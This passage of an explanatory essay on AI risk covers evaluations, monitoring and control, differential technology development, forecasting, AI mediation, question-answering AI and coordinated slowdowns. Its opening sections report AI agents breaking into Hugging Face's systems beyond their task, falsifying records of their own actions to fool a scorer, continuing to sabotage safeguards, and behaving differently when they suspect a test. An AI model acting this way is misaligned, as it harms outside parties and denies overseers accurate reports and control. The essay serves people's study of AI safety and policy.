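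The tests may also make models look better than they are, because a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would. Signals inside Mythos Preview suggested that it considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of conversations in Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests. When outside evaluators started Mythos Preview partway through sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

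Anthropic argues that its assessment would probably have detected consistent misalignment in Mythos Preview. In a post, Redwood Research questions how much the assessment can show, but suggests that its limits aren't critical yet, because models at this level of capability seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

There is stronger evidence that safeguards around a model can help. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. In the example with invented numbers, a 100-fold reduction in failures would more than offset a tenfold increase in tasks and a fivefold increase in damage per failure. OpenAI also calculates that its current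 monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

These results come from looking back at an incident that OpenAI already understood and had used to improve its monitoring. An unfamiliar kind of failure would be harder to catch. Still, OpenAI had many of these safeguards in July but had not applied them to the tests. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

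### Using AI to watch AI

People can't read everything that thousands of agents write. The three METR and Redwood investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

The AI made mistakes that METR's investigators failed to notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's malicious and deceptive act without making either quality clear. METR found no sign that the AI had lied to the investigators but could not rule this out. Without its help, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

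The records may also be unreliable. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR received different records from the ones the monitors use.

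As with safety studies, using several monitors helps most if they don't share blind spots, and copies of one model probably share many. OpenAI recommends overlapping and independent controls for computer security, and the same advice applies to AI that supervises AI.

Monitoring also works better when agents write down what they are planning. In July, they often described in plain words how they meant to deceive the scorer. But OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, is harder to monitor. If this continues in later models, one of the most useful safeguards will weaken as capability grows.

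Nobody outside OpenAI has yet established how training produced the behaviour seen in July. METR's investigation did not cover that question or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both, which could take weeks or months. Wildavsky thought societies learn from small failures, and the July incident was small enough to learn from. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and fears it might be the last.

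### Which jobs to give it

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for release. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned run of this training while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment on a smaller scale. It reports significant costs and delays to its research. So a developer is sometimes willing to slow down because of how its models behave, but defenders then wait longer for any help the next models could offer.

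Developers can also restrict a release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but that doesn't protect people from what a model does before release. The July break-ins all came from tests, and the worst incidents with Mythos Preview involved versions Anthropic had not finished training. A developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research still faces much of the risk, and so do other companies if the model gets out of its test environment.

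The task therefore matters as well as the model. Anthropic thought the benefits of Mythos Preview for defenders justified its risks, but urged defenders not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. An agent that searches an isolated copy of a hospital's software and suggests repairs is unlikely to hurt anyone even if it makes many mistakes, because staff can test each repair before installing it. An agent that installs the repairs itself would fix the flaws weeks sooner, leaving attackers less time to exploit them, but it could also shut down the hospital.

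## Can the helpful capabilities be built before, or without, the dangerous ones?

A hospital can decide whether an AI agent may install its own repairs, but only after somebody has built the agent. Some writers want to intervene earlier, by changing which capabilities are developed first. If defenders had good protection against a weapon before attackers had the weapon, society would get much of the benefit of powerful AI with less of the danger.

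### Speeding up one technology and slowing down another

Bostrom called this idea *differential technological development*. As Betz states it, the principle is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies. Only relative speed matters, so a government could follow the principle whether technology overall was advancing quickly or slowly.

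Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the principle for people who fund and regulate research. They drew on climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies. One technology can reduce the danger from another in several ways. Solar panels can replace a coal plant, carbon capture can make the plant cleaner, and a sea wall can protect people from flooding. Funders can use this only if they can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and consider AI and synthetic biology promising cases.

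Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a political side in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls his version "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the d also stands for decentralisation and democracy. *Preparing for Launch* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, treats d/acc partly as an answer to Bostrom's vulnerable world. New technologies could lead to disaster, but so could a response that destroys democracy or puts too much power in a few hands. Buterin therefore wants research on defences that need no central control. An air filter protects everyone in the room whoever governs the country, while the safety of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon depends on the people who run it.

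### Can people choose the order?

The principle is useful only if people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones and change when each arrives. General AI makes both difficult. A model that gets better at reasoning and programming also gets better at finding software flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers. A developer who trains a larger model can't choose to improve only its vaccine research.

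The past also gives little reason for confidence. IFP admits that almost nobody could have predicted where today's AI would come from. The chips that train it descend from graphics cards for video games. The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, came out of Google's research on understanding language, which the company wanted to use to improve search results and sell more advertising. A funder who wanted to delay dangerous AI in 2005 would have had no reason to worry about graphics cards or language research.

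IFP replies that people don't need to see far ahead. AI tends to improve fastest in fields where computers can process most of the knowledge as text or data, check answers quickly and put results to use at once. Programming has all these properties, while particle physicists have to wait for expensive experiments. Governments can also watch test results and the models that AI companies use internally. IFP calls the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". For cyber abilities, AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests a buffer of about four to seven months.

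The right response differs between fields. IFP thinks that speeding up defence may be enough in computer security, because defenders can use new AI as quickly as attackers can. In biology, vaccines and air disinfection take much longer to roll out than a virus takes to spread, so IFP also wants restrictions, such as the screening of DNA orders. Sometimes it is better to wait for better AI. When IFP published the essay, formally verifying all the software in power grids and hospitals would have been extremely expensive, but better AI could soon make it affordable. Meanwhile, governments can fix their slow procedures for buying software.

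IFP gives three examples of governments that changed the course of a technology. In 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only France and China acquired them in those years, and only four more countries have done so since, partly because the United States and its allies worked hard to stop the weapons from spreading. The Human Genome Project put genetic data in the public domain before companies could claim broad patents on it. Operation Warp Speed made a vaccine available sooner.

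These cases show that governments can hold back or speed up a technology whose use they already understand. They are weaker evidence that anyone can separate two uses of the same general technology. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for, and the vaccine arrived after the pandemic had begun. The DNA-screening software is a closer precedent, because researchers helped fix the flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it.

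### What to bring forward

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends developing three kinds of AI application sooner. Some would improve judgement, such as AI that makes forecasts or checks facts. Others would help people cooperate, by negotiating agreements or verifying that governments keep them. The rest address particular dangers, and include automated alignment research, better protection against the theft of AI models, and early detection of new pathogens.

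Forethought expects companies to build most profitable tools soon after they become possible, so it doesn't expect anyone to bring a valuable tool forward by decades. It thinks extra effort might gain only weeks for an obvious commercial product, but many months or even years for a tool that few customers would pay for. A gain of months can matter when AI improves quickly. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a defence that arrives six months sooner will face attackers whose models can handle tasks less than half as long.

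*Preparing for Launch* and Forethought's paper recommend several ways to gain this time:

- *Data and tests.* Researchers can collect examples of bad decisions, or save their working notes so that AI can learn how they work. They can also build a test that scores a task, which made rapid progress possible in Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments. IFP wants governments to release scientific data that sits unused on their computers, including the US drug regulator's records of drugs that failed.
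- *Computing power.* As AI does more research, progress in a field will depend more on how much computing power people give it. Forethought wants AI companies and governments to reserve some for protective work.
- *Money.* IFP wants public funding for work that benefits everybody but earns little, and longer grants to whole research organisations instead of small ones to individual professors, who spend almost half their time on grant paperwork.
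- *Early demand.* A tool protects nobody until people use it. Developers can make it easier to use and build a trusted brand, and public institutions can prepare to adopt it before it is ready.

A timetable with invented numbers shows how these efforts combine. Suppose that a dangerous tool will become available in month 24 and the defence against it in month 30, and that institutions then need a year to introduce the defence:

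| | Dangerous tool available | Defence invented | Defence in use | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | month 24 | month 30 | month 42 | 18 months |
| All AI research twice as fast | month 12 | month 15 | month 27 | 15 months |
| Defence invented 8 months sooner | month 24 | month 22 | month 34 | 10 months |
| Institutions ready, so introduction takes 3 months | month 24 | month 30 | month 33 | 9 months |
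| Both of these efforts | month 24 | month 22 | month 25 | 1 month |
| Both, but the work also brings the danger forward by 4 months | month 20 | month 22 | month 25 | 5 months |

Faster AI research in general helps very little here, because it doesn't shorten the year that institutions need. In the third row, researchers invent the defence before the dangerous tool, but people are still unprotected for ten months. Preparing institutions helps slightly more than speeding up invention by eight months, and it is less likely to help attackers. Protective research can also help attackers, since methods that improve a defensive AI often improve other AI.

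Forethought points out that a small group can usually speed up a good application on its own, while delaying a bad one more often requires wide agreement. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2006 between local strategies and those that need a majority. Forethought concludes that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be working on such applications, and that the right share could later exceed half.

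IFP disagrees with the original principle of differential technological development in one respect. It thinks the principle focuses on risk and neglects what people lose when useful technology comes late. It cites a list of medical technologies compiled by Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker, which includes better vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis. Together these technologies would save about 3.6 million lives a year, but they probably won't be available within five years unless somebody speeds them up. If a safety rule delayed all of them by a year, about 3.6 million people would die who could have been saved. Some safety rules may still be justified, but people who propose one should know which research it would delay.

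### What people have funded since

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025), the collection that *Preparing for Launch* introduces, contains 16 proposals, nine for science and seven for security. In a later call for more ideas, IFP describes what became of them. One inspired X-Labs, a new American programme for independent research organisations. A philanthropic fund will buy technical records from drug companies, and a bill on using AI to check scientific results is in preparation. Herbie Bradley, who proposed using AI to rewrite old open-source code and remove its memory errors, has received grants to explore founding a non-profit to do this.

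Of these four, only Bradley's project is mainly protective. NSF, the US government's science foundation, has committed $1.5 billion to X-Labs over ten years. That is $150 million a year, more than the roughly $100 million a year that IFP estimated for all technical research on AI misuse and misalignment. But the first X-Labs topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems, and the three topics NSF announced in September 2026 include "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". Better instruments might eventually detect a new virus, but NSF chooses the topics for American competitiveness and scientific challenge, not for their effect on risk.

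Much larger sums may follow. IFP reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases. That money could pay for a great deal of protection, or almost all of it could go to medicine.

Tools for judgement and cooperation have received far less. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, and participants started pilot projects in that time. Forethought's research informed the fellowship, according to its *Donate* page. Several of the projects are continuing, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter. The imbalance is as one would expect from IFP's argument, since better scientific instruments have buyers, while better ways to reach agreement mostly benefit people who never pay for them.

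### Better forecasts

Judgement is a good test of the whole idea, because better forecasts would help with almost any hazard, including ones that nobody has listed. Forecasting is also easy to score. In a tournament, people and AI systems give probabilities for events that will soon happen or not. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

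$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

AI has improved quickly by this measure. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores on its ForecastBench test, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best AI model. An extrapolation from earlier models suggested that AI would catch up in late 2026. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic had already finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of most human entrants.

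Tournament questions resemble many earlier events and have answers within weeks or months, whereas catastrophes give forecasters hardly any practice. If one system put the yearly risk of a global catastrophe at 0.1% and another put it at 0.3%, 50 years without a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.1 to 1. A good tournament record is therefore a much weaker reason to trust AI about extinction than about next month's election.

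AI forecasts could still help indirectly, if officials act on them. A government might ask how many months remain before open-weight models reach a certain level of capability, or whether a factory will deliver its masks on time. The answers will be known soon enough to check the forecasts, and they determine how much protection is ready when a danger arrives.

### Better agreements, and better persuasion

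In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could help small groups of people in Britain agree on divisive political questions. Each participant first wrote an opinion. The model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticised the statement that did best in a simulated vote, and the AI revised it.

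More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. In 56% of comparisons, they preferred the AI's statement to one that a human mediator had written from the same opinions. Groups were also less divided after the discussion. The AI's advantage is modest, but one system could serve thousands of groups at once, which no human mediator can do.

The participants were not bargaining over anything they could lose. Diplomats conceal what they would accept, and a government can sign a statement and then ignore it. Forethought hopes that AI could process each side's secrets confidentially and search many possible agreements for one that every side prefers. That would require far more trust than a discussion among strangers.

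To find a statement that people will accept, an AI has to predict what each of them will find convincing, and that skill can also be misused to persuade them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI can change people's minds by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

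So a society can't count on having AI mediators without AI propagandists. But some features of the mediator make it safer. Everybody in the group sees the same statement, anyone can criticise it, and nobody outside the group chooses the conclusion. A political party that talks to each voter privately has none of these limits. Tools for cooperation probably need such rules as much as they need better models, and governments and developers can write the rules now.

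Forethought acknowledges other dangers. Tools that help people coordinate could help a small clique seize and keep power. AI that lets people bind themselves to promises could let them bind themselves to threats as well, and groups might then compete to extort each other. It might also let people make important choices permanent before humanity is wise enough to make them.

### AI that answers questions but doesn't act

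Another approach is to build AI that has knowledge but no goals of its own, so that it answers questions without trying to make any particular outcome happen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a design called "Scientist AI" that has two parts. One develops theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. If some plausible theories imply that a drug works and others imply that it doesn't, the system might report a 70% chance that it works.

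Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use such a system for research, including research on safe AI. It could also act as a guardrail around AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high. If the guardrail worked, it would stop an agent from attacking Hugging Face's computers to learn how a test works.

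Such a guardrail has to be very accurate to be practical. Suppose agents propose a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. People would have to check roughly a hundred false alarms for each harmful action blocked, or switch the guardrail off when they were in a hurry.

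Narrow scientific systems already exist. AlphaFold, which contributed to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the shapes of proteins but doesn't plan or act. A system like this won't pursue something its users didn't intend, but people can still misuse it. The protein-design software was also narrow and had no goals, yet it produced toxins that the DNA companies' screening failed to recognise. A Scientist AI that could answer any question about viruses would need the same safeguards as any other powerful model.

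The usual objection to building an AI that only answers questions is that users will turn it into an agent. A user can ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program can do this automatically. GPT-4 was mainly a chatbot when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but within weeks a developer had published Auto-GPT, a program that prompted GPT-4 to set itself tasks and work through them. Auto-GPT did not work very well, but the same approach might work with a much more capable model.

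People also have strong reasons to want agents. The AI agents doing research in Chen and colleagues' study could run experiments through the night. A system that only answered questions would have needed a person to run each one. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted in 2016 that agents would outcompete AI tools for this reason, and because agents can choose what to learn next.

Bengio and colleagues don't think design alone is enough, and they expect that laws will also have to restrict dangerous agents. Carlsmith discusses a related proposal by Anthony Aguirre to build "tool AI" instead of AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith agrees that safer designs might provide many of the same benefits, but he expects people to lose more of them than Aguirre hopes. He also doubts that such a restriction could last forever, so he sees tool AI as a stage that gives people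 time to learn how to build agents safely. Even a temporary stage is valuable, because if a question-answering system can provide most of the benefit in medicine, there is less reason to rush to build an agent.

### Slowing the frontier so that protection can catch up

The other half of Bostrom's principle is to delay the danger. A later essay in Carlsmith's series on AI alignment examines ways to slow the development of the most capable AI. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but writes the series in a personal capacity. A company that is ahead can use its lead to do safety work. A company can also stop competing and publish safety research, though its rivals would continue. Otherwise, several developers have to slow down together.

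A slowdown helps only if protection advances in the meantime. In the first row of the earlier timetable, the defence depends on better AI. If developers paused all AI progress for a year in month 23, the dangerous tool would arrive in month 36 and the defence would come into use in month 54, so people would still be unprotected for 18 months. In the third row, researchers have already invented the defence by month 22. The same pause gives institutions time to introduce it by month 34, two months before the danger arrives. Bringing defences forward and slowing the frontier are therefore more useful together than separately.

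Many people think a slowdown is hopeless because each country has a reason to rush whatever its rival does. Carlsmith disagrees. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a government builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose the government values survival in a world it leads at 1, in a world its rival leads at 0.5, and in a shared world at 0.75, and that each side is equally likely to win a race. The government's expected results are:

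| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Government rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The government should rush if its rival does, but hold back if its rival holds back. With these numbers, it should hold back if it sees more than about a 46% chance that its rival will too. Trust and inspections can therefore change the outcome, which they couldn't if rushing were always better. The result also depends on how much a government values a world its rival leads. If it placed no value on such a world, and so valued a shared world at only 0.5, it would rush whatever its rival did.

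A government that doubts the danger would rush too. If it thought the risk was only 5% in a race and 1% without one, it would expect 0.95 from rushing alone and 0.74 from holding back. Carlsmith recognises that such beliefs could undermine any agreement. Evidence about how dangerous AI is may therefore help cooperation as much as diplomacy does.

He thinks regulation within one country could work much as it does in aviation. An AI company would have to convince a neutral regulator that its next system was safe, as an aircraft maker does. The regulator wouldn't build any AI, so it wouldn't gain control of the technology.

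An agreement between countries is much harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for large data centres and control the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. They can't easily see somebody working on a better algorithm. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stopped, a secret project with a share $s$ of their computing power would catch up after

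$$t = 8\log_2\frac{1}{s}\ \text{months}.$$

That is a little over two years for a project with 10% of the leaders' computing power, and about four and a half years for one with 1%. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the project with 10% might need anywhere from about one and a half years to almost four. Progress might also slow if fewer people worked on AI, or speed up if AI did the research. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could probably hold for at least a few years, but that a pause of decades might be impossible.

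In 2025, Buterin described an emergency brake of this kind in *d/acc: one year later*. Makers of AI chips for large data centres would build in a control that stops the chips unless international bodies renew their permission every week. The world could then cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin prefers to rely on defences and on making people liable for the damage they cause, and suggests the brake in case these are not enough.

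The brake is also an example of what opponents fear, because whoever could stop the world's computers would have enormous power. Carlsmith worries most about this, especially if one country or coalition used AI-powered military superiority to impose a slowdown on everyone else. He also takes seriously the risk that democracies would slow down and lose their lead to an authoritarian state, which might then dominate permanently. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. But an unrestrained race could concentrate power too, and a slowdown might give countries time to protect their checks and balances.

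Others object that delay means losing progress. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. IFP cites the calls for a pause after GPT-4 as an example of proposals that don't take the loss of progress seriously enough. According to Betz's map of his 2014 book, Bostrom also raised the objection that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large research effort is under way, so an early start gives people longer to get ready. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2014, because the large research effort has existed for years.

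Carlsmith accepts that waiting has risks of its own. If other existential dangers amount to 0.1% a year, a five-year pause adds about half a percentage point of risk. That would be well worth it if the pause cut the risk from AI from 20% to 10%. If the risk from AI was only 1% to begin with, the pause would have to halve it to offset the added risk. He therefore criticises advocates who would pause even for a very small risk, or who would end a pause only after a formal proof of safety. He would rather have people weigh the benefits and drawbacks at each new level of capability, and he thinks several years of delay would probably be worthwhile if everyone actually slowed down.

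Someone would then have to decide when development could resume. A national regulator can keep a company's secrets, but the United States would be unlikely to show its best algorithms to an international body whose staff might pass them on to China. Secret projects could use any leaked algorithms, which would shorten the pause. Forethought suggests that AI systems could act as arms inspectors that examine a project and report only whether it followed the rules. Both governments would first have to be convinced that the inspector was honest and that neither of them had tampered with it.
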